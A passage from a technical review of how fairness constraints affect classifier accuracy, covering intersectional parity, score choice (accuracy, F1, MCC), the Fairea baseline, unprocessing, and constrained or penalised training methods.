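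Now suppose the base rates are crossed, with 50% and 20% for men of the two races and 20% and 50% for women. Each sex and each race averages 35%, so a perfect predictor satisfies parity for sex and race separately. Requiring intersectional parity lowers its accuracy by 15 points. The table adds a mixed case and shows all losses in percentage points.

| Base rates: men A, men B; women A, women B | Parity by sex | Parity by race | Both, checked separately | Intersectional parity |
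|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40; 30, 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50, 20; 20, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 50, 30; 25, 45 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

With four equal-sized subgroups and a perfect predictor, intersectional parity causes no more accuracy loss than parity on sex and race separately if the two subgroups with the highest base rates share a sex or a race. If they share neither, the extra loss is half the difference between the second- and third-highest base rates. In the mixed case, this is (45 − 30) / 2 = 7.5 points.

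A developer can therefore get a rough idea of the added loss from a table of subgroup base rates. If each attribute lowers the base rate by a similar amount whatever the value of the other, marginal fairness already accounts for most or all of the loss. The added loss is largest when the effect of one attribute reverses depending on the other. Unequal subgroup sizes and imperfect predictions change the amount of loss, and the formula from Xian and colleagues can account for both.

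### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so any loss under these criteria comes from imperfect prediction.

The table shows how the loss for the two groups with base rates of 60% and 40% depends on what the features reveal. In the first row, the developer knows only which group each person belongs to. In the middle row, p is spread evenly as before. In the last row, the developer knows the true labels.

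| What the developer knows | Accuracy without a constraint | Loss under statistical parity | Loss under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group only | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Partial information | 71.25% | 1.25 points | 0.56 points |
| The true label | 100% | 10 points | 0 points |

With partial information, a threshold of 0.5 gives true-positive rates of 78% and 61% for the two groups. Thresholds of about 0.56 and 0.43 bring both rates to 71%. Perfect information removes the loss from equal opportunity but greatly increases the loss from statistical parity, because no uncertain cases remain and every changed prediction is a mistake. A developer who buys better data to reduce the effect of a fairness constraint should first check which criterion applies.

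Equalized odds is harder to meet because one threshold per subgroup usually cannot match both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across subgroups. Hardt and colleagues' method therefore makes some decisions at random. The developer must choose a pair of rates that is achievable in every subgroup, so the subgroup that is hardest to predict limits the rest. Adding subgroups can shrink the set of such pairs but cannot enlarge it. If a model has little useful information about older Black women, for example, equalized odds may require it to predict less accurately for everyone else.

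### Calibration and the loss that a method adds

Developers have only scores that estimate the true probabilities. Xian and colleagues proved a limit on how much error this adds under statistical parity. If the scores are wrong by 3 percentage points on average, their method of setting thresholds produces a fair classifier whose error rate is at most 6 points above the lowest possible one. If the scores are calibrated within each group, the method also produces the best fair classifier derivable from them.

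Calibrating scores within subgroups need not cost accuracy. Take all the members of a subgroup who have the score v, and let m be the share of them who are truly positive. Their average squared error, which is the average squared difference between the score and the label, is

m(1 − m) + (m − v)²

Replacing v with m removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so it lowers squared error whenever the score was wrong. Subgroups may overlap, so correcting one can introduce an error in another, but each correction still lowers the total squared error. Because that total cannot fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end if the developer ignores very small errors and very small groups.

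The invented lender gave 90 disabled women a score of 0.3, although 70% of them would repay. Correcting the score to 0.7 lowers their average squared error from 0.37 to 0.21. It also moves them above the approval threshold, which raises the lender's overall accuracy from 75.1% to about 75.5%. A correction changes accuracy only if it moves scores across the threshold, and it can then only raise accuracy, provided the developer knows m, which is hard to estimate in small subgroups.

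Calibration does not produce parity, however. After the correction, the lender approves every disabled woman but still approves only half of non-disabled women and half of disabled men. The gap is again 50 points, now in favour of disabled women. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that calibrated scores can even hide deliberate discrimination. In their hypothetical example, 20% of both Black and white defendants would reoffend. A judge sorts Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, assigns every white defendant a risk of 20%, and detains everyone above 30%. The scores are calibrated for both races, but the judge detains only Black defendants.

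Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, measured how close existing methods come to the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness constraint with unlimited data and computing power. They developed an algorithm to estimate this limit. Apart from estimation error, the estimate cannot be below the true limit, and no actual classifier that satisfies the constraint can exceed it. If a classifier's accuracy is close to the estimate, both must therefore be near the limit.

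Wang and colleagues tested five mitigation methods under equalized odds on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset about high school students. On Adult and COMPAS, the two adjustable methods came very close to the limit when they started from a nearly optimal classifier. Another survey had already counted nearly 400 methods, and Wang and colleagues conclude that there is little to gain from developing more for such datasets. But they trained the classifiers on the entire dataset, including the test data. The result shows that the methods can find nearly the best trade-off when data are plentiful, but not that they will do so for a subgroup of 50 people.

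Better data can change the limit. Wang and colleagues erased 10% of men's feature values in the Adult dataset and 10%, 50% or 70% of women's, then filled the blanks with the most common value. As they erased more of the women's data, both the highest achievable accuracy and the accuracy of the mitigation method they tested fell. For a subgroup with poor records, collecting the missing information may therefore reduce the loss more than switching methods.

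*No-Free-Fairness* (2026), however, proves that with limited data no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance across subgroups, even when the labels contain no noise and a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. This is because several rules may fit the available data equally well but differ greatly on a subgroup. A developer therefore needs some assumption about the problem, or an explicit fairness constraint, in addition to accurate training data. The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not predict a disparity on any particular dataset.

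### Whether biased labels create the loss

All these calculations treat the recorded labels as correct. Some researchers argue that the accuracy loss is partly an illusion because the labels are biased. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with recorded labels.
2. The records wrongly mark some people as negative, and do so more often in disadvantaged subgroups.
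3. Without these mistakes, the subgroups' base rates would be equal, or at least closer together.
4. The test data contain the same mistakes as the training data.
5. The fairness constraint mainly changes predictions for people whose recorded labels are wrong.

If all five hold, a fair model can be less accurate on the records but more accurate about the people. Suppose half of each of the four equal subgroups is truly positive, but the records show 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. A model that reproduces the records scores 100% on the test data but is right about only 85% of people. Replacing it with a model that predicts every true label would satisfy statistical parity and raise true accuracy by 15 points, but the test data would show a 15-point loss.

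The fifth premise is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer instead reaches parity by taking the model that reproduces the records and accepting more people at random until each subgroup's acceptance rate is 50%. This model also scores 85% on the test data, but it is right about only 79% of people, because most of the additional people it accepts are truly negative. A model can satisfy parity by making the right number of positive predictions in each subgroup, even if it makes many of them for the wrong people.

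Biased labels can also make the accuracy loss from equal opportunity look smaller than it is. The model that reproduces the records has a recorded true-positive rate of 100% in every subgroup, so it appears to satisfy the criterion with no loss of accuracy. Its true-positive rates measured against the true labels are 100%, 80%, 60% and 40%.

Some experiments support the argument. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), Wick and colleagues added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) and concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarises their finding as a positive relationship between the two when the test labels are fair. But under selection bias, where the data misrepresent who is in the population, every fairness method the team tried failed except one that also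 learned from unlabelled data. The argument therefore applies more clearly to wrong labels than to unrepresentative samples.

*ABCFair* (2024) tested the idea on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The models were trained on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones, and the methods that did best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is strong evidence that the choice of test labels can reverse a ranking of methods, but it comes from one dataset.

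The main objection is that developers can seldom check the second and third premises. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and police records omit unnoticed crimes. Unbiased labels are usually missing, which is why *ABCFair* calls for more datasets with two sets of labels. Some researchers accept a loss on the recorded labels anyway. *MIFair* (2026), which proposes a training method for intersectional fairness, describes some decrease in accuracy as expected and sometimes even desirable, since fairness often requires departing from the original data.

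But a difference in recorded base rates may come from biased labels, from real differences in income or health that past discrimination helped to cause, or from both. If the differences are real, the predictions changed to achieve parity are wrong about people's actual outcomes, even if there are good reasons to accept those errors. A developer who claims that the accuracy loss is not real should therefore explain how the labels came to be wrong and, where possible, independently check a sample of them in each subgroup.

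## Measuring the loss with accuracy, F1 and other scores

The same fairness constraint can appear to lower performance by one percentage point or by fifteen, depending on which score a developer chooses. Some reported losses come entirely from how researchers averaged a score or which models they compared.

### Why accuracy can miss a loss

Most scores combine the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN):

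precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the true-positive rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well predictions and labels agree, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right).

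Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a positive label. A model finds 120 of them and wrongly accepts 60 others. After retraining under a fairness constraint, it finds 90 and wrongly accepts 40.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| F1, positive class | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| F1, negative class | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Macro F1 | 77.3% | 72.8% |
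| Support-weighted F1 | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| MCC | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Accuracy falls by only one point because having 20 fewer false positives offsets most of the 30 lost true positives. In lending, those 30 would be creditworthy applicants whom the lender now refuses. F1 for the positive class falls by almost nine points because it leaves out the true negatives, which make up most of the correct predictions. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real experiments. When they went from one protected attribute to two, the average accuracy loss hardly changed but the F1 loss roughly doubled.

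A weakness of F1 is that it depends on which label counts as positive. Swapping the labels in this example would reduce the reported loss to less than half a point. MCC gives the same value either way. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommend it because a model scores highly only if it does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix, whereas accuracy and F1 can overstate performance when one label is much more common.

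F1 can also change simply because a model accepts more or fewer people. If the original model accepted more applicants and reached 150 true and 110 false positives, its accuracy would fall to 84% but its F1 would rise to 65.2%. A fairness method with this effect could be reported as lowering accuracy or as improving F1, although lowering the threshold might have the same effect without any fairness method. A developer should therefore set the unconstrained model's threshold to maximise F1 too before measuring an F1 loss.

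The right score depends on how people will use the predictions. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an advertiser who can afford to reach a fixed number of people and wants as many of them as possible to have low incomes. That advertiser needs high precision for the unfavourable label, a score that earlier fairness studies had not reported. A disease detection system needs high recall for the disease.

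All these scores judge yes-or-no decisions. Log loss judges the probabilities behind them:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of people, p is the predicted probability of a positive label, and y is the true label. Lower values are better. A person who turns out positive adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if it gave 0.1. When the invented lender corrects its score for 90 disabled women from 0.3 to 0.7, their average log loss falls from 0.95 to 0.61. But log loss can't measure the accuracy lost when a method only moves the thresholds, because the probabilities stay the same.

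### Three ways to report F1

Many papers report a single F1 without specifying which version. F1 for the favourable class uses only the formula above. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Support-weighted F1 weights each label's score by its share of the people. In the example, the three versions fall by about 9, 4.5 and 2 points.

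*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes weighted F1 as behaving similarly to accuracy and questions why it would be preferred, since accuracy is easier to interpret. The term "macro F1" is also ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the per-class F1 scores, while others average precision and recall first and calculate F1 from those averages. The results can differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the loss is 4.5 points under the first formula and 3.4 under the second.

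Mixing these versions in one table can create a loss that does not exist. This may have happened in the main results table of *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that searches for fairer random forests. The table covers fairness on one attribute at a time. For race in the Adult data, it includes these figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
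|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random forest | 84.1% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 83.8% | 0.559 |
| FairRF | 85.5% | 82.9% | 76.0% | 78.4% | 0.585 |

FairRF appears to gain accuracy and lose more than five points of F1. d'Aloisio and colleagues say lower precision, recall and F1 are to be expected when fairness improves. But recall is identical to accuracy for every plain random forest, logistic regression and support vector machine in the table, while FairRF's recall does not match its accuracy on any dataset. Support weighting always makes the two equal, because weighting each label's recall by the label's share of the people gives the number of correct predictions divided by the number of people, which is accuracy.

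Another method, micro averaging, pools the counts for all labels before calculating a score. It would also make recall equal accuracy, but *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that it makes precision and F1 equal accuracy too, and here they differ.

The MCC column is another way to check whether precision and recall are macro averages, because with two labels MCC² = (2 × macro precision − 1) × (2 × macro recall − 1). FairRF's precision and recall give an MCC of 0.585, exactly as reported, so they look like macro averages. The plain forest's precision and recall would give 0.677, but its reported MCC is 0.559.

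If 24.8% of the people have a positive label, as in the version of Adult with 45,222 records, the plain forest's accuracy and MCC imply a macro F1 of about 77.9% and a weighted F1 of 83.8%, which is the figure in the table. With macro averaging for both models, FairRF would have gained about half a point of F1 instead of losing five. d'Aloisio and colleagues do not state how they averaged F1, so this is an inference, but the numbers fit it closely.

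### Checking against a constant classifier

A model that gives everyone the same label is useless, but it has no fairness gap. Its positive rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate are the same in every subgroup (all 0% or all 100%), so it satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its accuracy equals the share of people who have the label it predicts, so accuracy can be high when that label is common.

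Readers of a claim of perfect fairness should therefore compare the model's accuracy with the share of the most common label. Other signs of a constant classifier are a macro recall of exactly 50% and a missing MCC. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, notes that the MCC formula can be undefined when two of the four counts are zero.

The check casts doubt on some results in *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025). Its method trains a neural network to reduce prediction errors and subgroup gaps together. One version penalises gaps in positive rates, another gaps in true-positive rates, and a third both. On COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, all three versions had intersectional gaps of exactly zero.

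| Dataset | Unconstrained accuracy | APFEx, one penalty | APFEx, both penalties | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.12% | 45.78% | 54.22% | 54.5% |
| Adult | 83.30% | 76.03% | 76.11% | 76.1% |
| German Credit | 77.24% | 68.50% | 68.50% | 70.0% |

The last column comes from the two studies by Chen and colleagues, so small differences are expected. The two APFEx accuracies on COMPAS add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if one model predicted that every defendant would reoffend and the other that none would, because each would be right wherever the other was wrong. It would also explain why their standard deviations over ten runs are identical, at 1.30 points. The same pattern appears on a heart disease dataset, where the accuracies are 42.43% and 57.57%, both with a standard deviation of 5.55 points.

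Mondal and colleagues do not report the counts of each prediction, so the table alone cannot prove that the models were constant. But a model that made both predictions would be extremely unlikely to produce these gaps, because its rates would have to be exactly equal in subgroups of different sizes, in every run. Mondal and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on COMPAS to an "inherent trade-off in this dataset". If the models were constant, the loss of 11 to 19 points came from collapsed training and cannot be used to estimate how accurate a fair model could be.

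Their results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, do not have this problem. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, with subgroups based on gender and hair colour. APFEx kept the intersectional gaps to 3 points or less and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

### The Fairea baseline

A method that falls short of a constant classifier may still be doing something equally crude, such as replacing some of its predictions with a fixed label. Hort, Zhang, Sarro and Harman designed a test for this, called Fairea, and presented it at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021). It works as follows:

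1. Train the original model and record its performance and fairness gap.
2. Pick 10% of its predictions at random and replace them with the most common label in the data. Record the performance and gap again.
3. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, at which point the model is a constant classifier. Average each step over many repetitions.
4. Plot the results and join them with a line.
5. Plot the mitigation method on the same chart and see where it falls.

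| Fairea level | Fairness gap | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Smaller | Better |
| Good trade-off | Smaller | Worse, but above the line |
| Poor trade-off | Smaller | Worse, and below the line |
| Inverted trade-off | Larger | Better |
| Lose-lose | Larger | Worse |

For accuracy, the line is easy to calculate. If a share m of the predictions is replaced, then on average

accuracy = (1 − m) × original accuracy + m × share of the most common label

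gap = (1 − m) × original gap

If half the predictions of the model in the earlier example were randomly replaced with negative ones, its gap would halve and its accuracy would fall from 86% to 83%, since 80% of the people have a negative label. A method that halves the gap with an accuracy of 85% therefore achieves a good trade-off, while one with an accuracy of 82% does worse than random replacement. Fairea can also measure how far a method is from the line, using the area between them.

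Fairea does not work with every score. Replacing predictions with the most common label raises recall for that label, so performance and fairness improve together, leaving no trade-off to plot. Chen and colleagues therefore used Fairea only with accuracy, MCC and macro averages in their 2022 study. Their 2023 study applied the same five levels to intersectional gaps.

How much accuracy a method can lose and still offer a "good" trade-off also depends on the dataset. In the FairRF table, the plain random forest is 64.9% accurate on COMPAS, where the most common label covers about 54.5% of people. A method that halved the fairness gap there could lose five points of accuracy and still count as good. On MEPS, the forest is 85.9% accurate and the most common label covers 82.8% of people, so the same method could lose only about 1.5 points.

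The line can be far below what is achievable. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, the best thresholds reach parity with a loss of 1.25 points. A constant classifier loses 21.25 points, so Fairea would rate a method that lost 20 points as good. Fairea can identify methods worse than a crude alternative, but a good rating does not mean the loss is small or necessary.

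### Drawing a Pareto frontier

Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness, so one result per method gives an incomplete comparison. Suppose method A has an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 8 points, while method B has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 3 points. Neither is better on both measures. With a stricter setting, A might reach a gap of 3 points with an accuracy of 83%, which would beat B, or 79%, which would be worse than B. To find out which, a developer has to run both methods at many settings and compare their Pareto frontiers.

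The developer divides the data into training, validation and test sets, then trains a model at each setting on the training set. The developer compares the models on the validation set and discards any model if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The developer then plots the remaining models' results on the test set.

Choosing the models on the test set would make the frontier look better than it is. If 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, their results on 500 test cases will vary by about 1.8 points by chance. The best of them could appear about four points too accurate if their errors were unrelated. Similar models tend to make the same errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Choosing the model with the smallest gap on the test set would likewise make its gap look smaller than it is.

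A single split of the data may also favour one method by chance. Researchers therefore repeat the whole procedure with new random splits, use the same splits for every method, and report how much the results vary. The studies discussed here used between 10 and 50 repetitions. More repetitions make the average steadier, but they do not add people to a subgroup that has only 30 members.

Summarizing a frontier can hide the accuracy loss. To compare FairRF with methods that return a single model, d'Aloisio and colleagues average the scores of all the models FairRF returns, so the resulting combination of accuracy and fairness may not match any actual model. For intersectional fairness, they count how often each method's results appear on the combined frontier. FairRF appears more often than FairHOME, but the count doesn't measure how much accuracy either method loses. The difference in accuracy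 between two frontiers at the same fairness gap is more useful.

### Comparing methods at equal levels of constraint

Even a comparison of frontiers can mislead if the methods start from different models. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify this as one of two common errors in studies that compare fairness methods with post-processing, which sets a separate threshold for each group after training. The other is comparing methods that meet the constraint to different degrees. Researchers usually require post-processing to meet it exactly, while the competing methods meet it only partly.

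For example, a fairness-trained model might be 84% accurate with a gap of 5 points, while a post-processed model is 81% accurate with no gap. The first model's higher accuracy may come from better underlying scores and a looser constraint if, without any constraint, its scores could support 87% accuracy and the second model's only 82%.

Cruz and Hardt remove both differences with a procedure they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness, ignore the constraint, and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, which shows how good the model's scores are. They can then post-process the same scores to match the competing method's fairness gap.

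They tested this on five large census datasets from Ding and colleagues, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. On each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings for each. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation set and selected the most accurate one. They then adjusted its thresholds to allow different gaps in equalized odds, in steps of one percentage point, and measured the results on the test set.

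With the thresholds applied, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every level of fairness on every dataset, within 95% confidence intervals. Further experiments, including one on MEPS, gave consistent results. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage of more complicated methods came from unequal comparisons.

On three of the five census datasets, however, the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores had used a fairness method. Some fairness methods also produced higher test accuracy than ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since one method took about ten times as long to train as the model it started from. A study can therefore underestimate the loss, or report a gain, if it gives the fairness method more computing time than the unconstrained model.

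The experiments used only tabular data, with up to four racial groups and no intersectional subgroups. On the income dataset, the most accurate model started with a gap of 38 points across four groups, but only 16 points when the data included just the two largest. Combining race with sex or age would create smaller subgroups, whose thresholds are harder to estimate, so the result may not carry over to them.

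## Training a model under fairness constraints or penalties

Group-specific thresholds work best when the decision-maker knows each applicant's subgroup. Building the fairness requirement into training can remove that need, because the finished model need not use the protected attributes, although the training data must contain them. A developer can impose the requirement as a constraint, so that the training algorithm searches for the most accurate model within a set limit on unfairness. The developer can instead add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the algorithm minimises, so that training trades off unfairness against prediction errors.

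### A learner and an auditor

Constraining every subgroup can require a very large number of constraints. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, handle a small number with a method called exponentiated gradient reduction. It gives each group's constraint a weight, trains a classifier to minimise errors plus the weighted violations, raises the weights of the constraints that the classifier violates, and repeats. The output is a mixture of the trained classifiers. Every weight must be updated in every round, so the method becomes impractical when there are very many subgroups, as Kearns and colleagues note.

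Their own algorithm replaces the list with a search. It treats training as a game between two programs, a learner that picks classifiers and an auditor that picks subgroups. When the criterion is equal false-positive rates, the game goes like this:

1. The learner trains a classifier for accuracy alone.
2. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted difference between its false-positive rate and the overall rate. If the difference exceeds the limit γ, the auditor puts a price on it.
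3. The learner trains a new classifier, using the average of all the auditor's prices so far.
4. The auditor examines an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far and again prices the worst violation it can find.
5. The two programs repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, and the output is the final mixture.

A fairness penalty changes how much each error counts in training. Suppose a subgroup contains 20% of the truly negative people and has too many false positives. With an average penalty of λ, a false positive inside the subgroup counts as 1 + 0.8λ errors, and one outside it counts as 1 − 0.2λ. Kearns and colleagues capped the penalty at 10 in their experiments, and averaging that with the starting penalty of zero gives 5 in the second round. A false positive then counts as five errors inside the subgroup and zero outside it, so the second classifier is likely to overcorrect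 and produce too many false positives among everyone else. Later rounds spread the penalties over more subgroups, and overcorrections in different directions tend to cancel out in the mixture of classifiers.

The user decides each case by drawing one classifier from the mixture at random. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different decisions. The fairness guarantee applies to the average over those draws.

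One version of the algorithm provably finds, with high probability and in a reasonable number of rounds, a mixture whose error is close to the lowest possible under the constraint and whose violations barely exceed γ. This guarantee assumes that both players have an "oracle", a program that always finds the best answer to its problem. The learner's oracle would have to return the classifier with the lowest total loss, given the loss for each label for each person, and the auditor's would have to do the same for subgroups.

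No known program can do this quickly on every dataset, because finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as learning a classifier. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that, under size-weighted statistical parity, the subgroup with the largest violation is the one whose share of the accepted applicants differs most from its share of the refused applicants. At the invented lender, this subgroup is non-disabled men, who make up 55% of accepted applicants and 44% of refused ones. Searching for this subgroup therefore amounts to searching for the rule, based on protected attributes alone, that best predicts who gets accepted.

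In practice, Kearns and colleagues replace each oracle with a pair of linear regressions. One predicts the loss from assigning a positive label, the other predicts the loss from assigning a negative label, and the program picks the label with the lower predicted loss. They also use a simpler version of the game, which is certain to converge only in the limit. These substitutions void the guarantee, and the auditor can miss the worst subgroup, so the unfairness it reports is a lower bound on the true value.

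### The first experiments

In 2018, Kearns and colleagues tested on four datasets whether so many constraints would severely reduce accuracy. They used the algorithm to train linear classifiers to have equal false-positive rates across all subgroups that can be defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of the protected attributes.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Protected features | Error of a constant classifier |
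|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 128 | 18 | 30% |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 10 | 4 | 49% |
| Student (school grades) | 396 | 30 | 5 | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | 14 | 3 | 50% |

Law School and Adult were originally much larger, but Kearns and colleagues took random samples with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

On Communities and Crime, size-weighted unfairness fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup whose truly negative members make up a tenth of the data, this shrinks a 26-point difference in false-positive rates to less than 5 points. Further reductions in unfairness raised the error rate by progressively larger amounts. On Student, eliminating unfairness raised the error rate by 2 points. On Law School, each reduction in unfairness raised the error rate by about the same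 amount, and on Adult, reductions that raised it slightly alternated with reductions that raised it much more.

Kearns and colleagues also trained models for marginal fairness, using their own version of the method from Agarwal and colleagues. On three of the four datasets, these models remained much less fair to subgroups than models trained for subgroup fairness. On the fourth, Law School, marginal training achieved nearly the same subgroup fairness. Having few protected attributes does not explain this result, because Adult has fewer than Law School and showed a large difference.

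Training was imperfect in some of these experiments. On Student, marginal training added more than 3 points of error and still left unfairness at 0.002, although a model that was fair to every subgroup, and therefore also satisfied the marginal constraints, added only 2 points. Elsewhere, a few marginally trained models slightly outperformed the subgroup algorithm at its own task, which Kearns and colleagues attribute to the imperfect substitutes for the oracles. The measured losses therefore include some error that a better search would have avoided.

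The paper's abstract calls the accuracy costs "mild". That is reasonable for Student, where a loss of 2 points means about eight more mistakes among 396 students. It is harder to accept for Communities and Crime, where a loss of 4 points means a third more errors, or about 80 more misclassified communities. A constant classifier would be wrong 30% of the time on that dataset, so the fairer model loses more than a fifth of the original model's advantage over a constant classifier.

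Kearns and colleagues measured all these figures on their training data, to study the algorithm rather than how well its results carry over to new data. A linear model with 128 features, trained on fewer than 2,000 records, will usually be more accurate and fairer on its training data than on new data. The experiments do not show whether the loss from the constraint would be larger or smaller on new communities.

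On the Adult dataset, the error was still swinging up and down after about 180,000 rounds, and a stricter limit did not reliably produce a higher error. Kearns and colleagues drew the Pareto frontier from the mixtures reached in any round, under any limit. The frontier therefore shows the best trade-offs between error and unfairness found at any point during training, and a developer who sets a particular limit γ cannot expect the final model to match one of them.

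They checked the auditor in a small case, using only two protected features of Communities and Crime, the white and Black shares of the population, and measuring unfairness directly for 400 subgroups. At first, communities with many white and few Black residents had the higher false-positive rate. The pattern had reversed by round 7 and switched back by round 13, as expected from a learner that overreacts to early penalties. By round 1,301, the largest violation had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. The regressions therefore worked well with two protected features, but checking them this way is not feasible with 18.

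### Finding the best constrained model exactly

Němeček and colleagues also alternate between training and auditing, but use a mixed-integer solver for both. This kind of solver can find the best solution to a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as labels of 0 or 1. It starts without fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, a second search looks for a subgroup for which the classifier violates the fairness limit. If there is one, the solver rejects the classifier, adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. The result is a single model rather than a mixture.

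They tested this on five prediction tasks from the 2018 US census survey for California, again with linear classifiers and equal false-positive rates. Each run used 10,000 records for training, another 10,000 for testing and up to four hours of computing. They set the limit γ to 0.01, except on one task where the unconstrained model already met that limit, so they used 0.005 instead.

The protected attributes in these tasks define between 1,229 and 56 million subgroups, but the solver never needed constraints for more than 47 of them. Once those few dozen constraints hold, nearly all the others hold automatically, which weakens the argument that more subgroups must mean a much larger loss of accuracy. This is partly because the fairness definition weights subgroups by size, and at a limit of 0.01 it exempts any subgroup whose members with negative labels make up less than 1% of the data.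 A definition that gives small subgroups full weight could require many more constraints.

The trained models met the limit almost exactly on the training data. On the test data, violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. Němeček and colleagues present accuracy in charts and describe the drop as "modest", and as negligible in some cases. The comparison is fairer than the one from 2018 because the same solver produced the constrained and unconstrained models, and accuracy was measured on new data.

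They also ran GerryFair, the software version of the learner-auditor algorithm, with at least as much computing time. When predicting public health coverage, it had low accuracy and exceeded the limit even on the training data. In a separate audit of 50,000 records per task, the solver consistently found linear subgroups with notably more unfairness than those GerryFair's auditor found. Models that passed the 2018 audit with 18 protected features may therefore be less fair than they appeared.

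How a developer defines the subgroups also affects accuracy. Constraints on subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes allowed more accurate classifiers than constraints on subgroups defined by every weighted sum, because the weighted sums include all the simple combinations. Combinations are also easier to interpret. In the data on commuting times, the combination with the largest violation was white women, while the weighted sum with the largest violation had 18 coefficients and no obvious meaning.

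The solver's main weakness is that it scales poorly. It handles linear classifiers and very short lists of rules, but with somewhat longer lists it sometimes failed to find a good model in the time allowed. Exact training avoids the accuracy lost to a poor search, but even an optimal linear classifier may be less accurate than a fair neural network because it is a simpler model.

### Penalties on unequal outcomes

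For neural networks, most developers use a penalty:

training objective = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

The weight λ determines how much prediction loss can increase in exchange for less unfairness. To enforce differential fairness, Foulds and colleagues use the penalty max(0, ε − ε₁), where ε₁ is a target. Once ε is below the target, the penalty is zero and training only reduces prediction loss. They trained small networks for 500 steps and left out the penalty for the first 50 so that the networks could first learn something about the task. The table shows how the results on Adult varied with the target, with subgroups defined by race, gender and nationality.

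| Target ε₁ | Accuracy | F1 | ε from probabilities | ε from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.9% | 60.2% | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| Same as in the data | 83.9% | 60.0% | 1.63 | 2.03 |
| 0.223 (the 80% rule) | 82.3% | 52.0% | 0.38 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 81.1% | 47.0% | 0.43 | 1.60 |

In Foulds and colleagues' results, the strictest fairness target lowered F1 by 13 points, more than a fifth of its original value. They call the loss of performance modest, which may describe the drop in accuracy better than the drop in F1. Some of the drop in F1 may come from the model making fewer positive predictions, which a different threshold could partly undo.

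The last two columns show a common problem with penalties, which can equalize average predicted probabilities without equalizing decisions. Gradient-based training needs a measure that changes smoothly, so the penalty uses predicted probabilities rather than the yes-or-no decisions people receive. Suppose everyone in one subgroup has a predicted probability of 0.3, while half of another subgroup has 0.6 and the other half has zero. Both subgroups average 0.3, so the penalty is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts nobody from the first and half of the second. On Adult, the strictest target left average probabilities differing by a factor of at most 1.5, while the rates of positive decisions differed by a factor of up to five.

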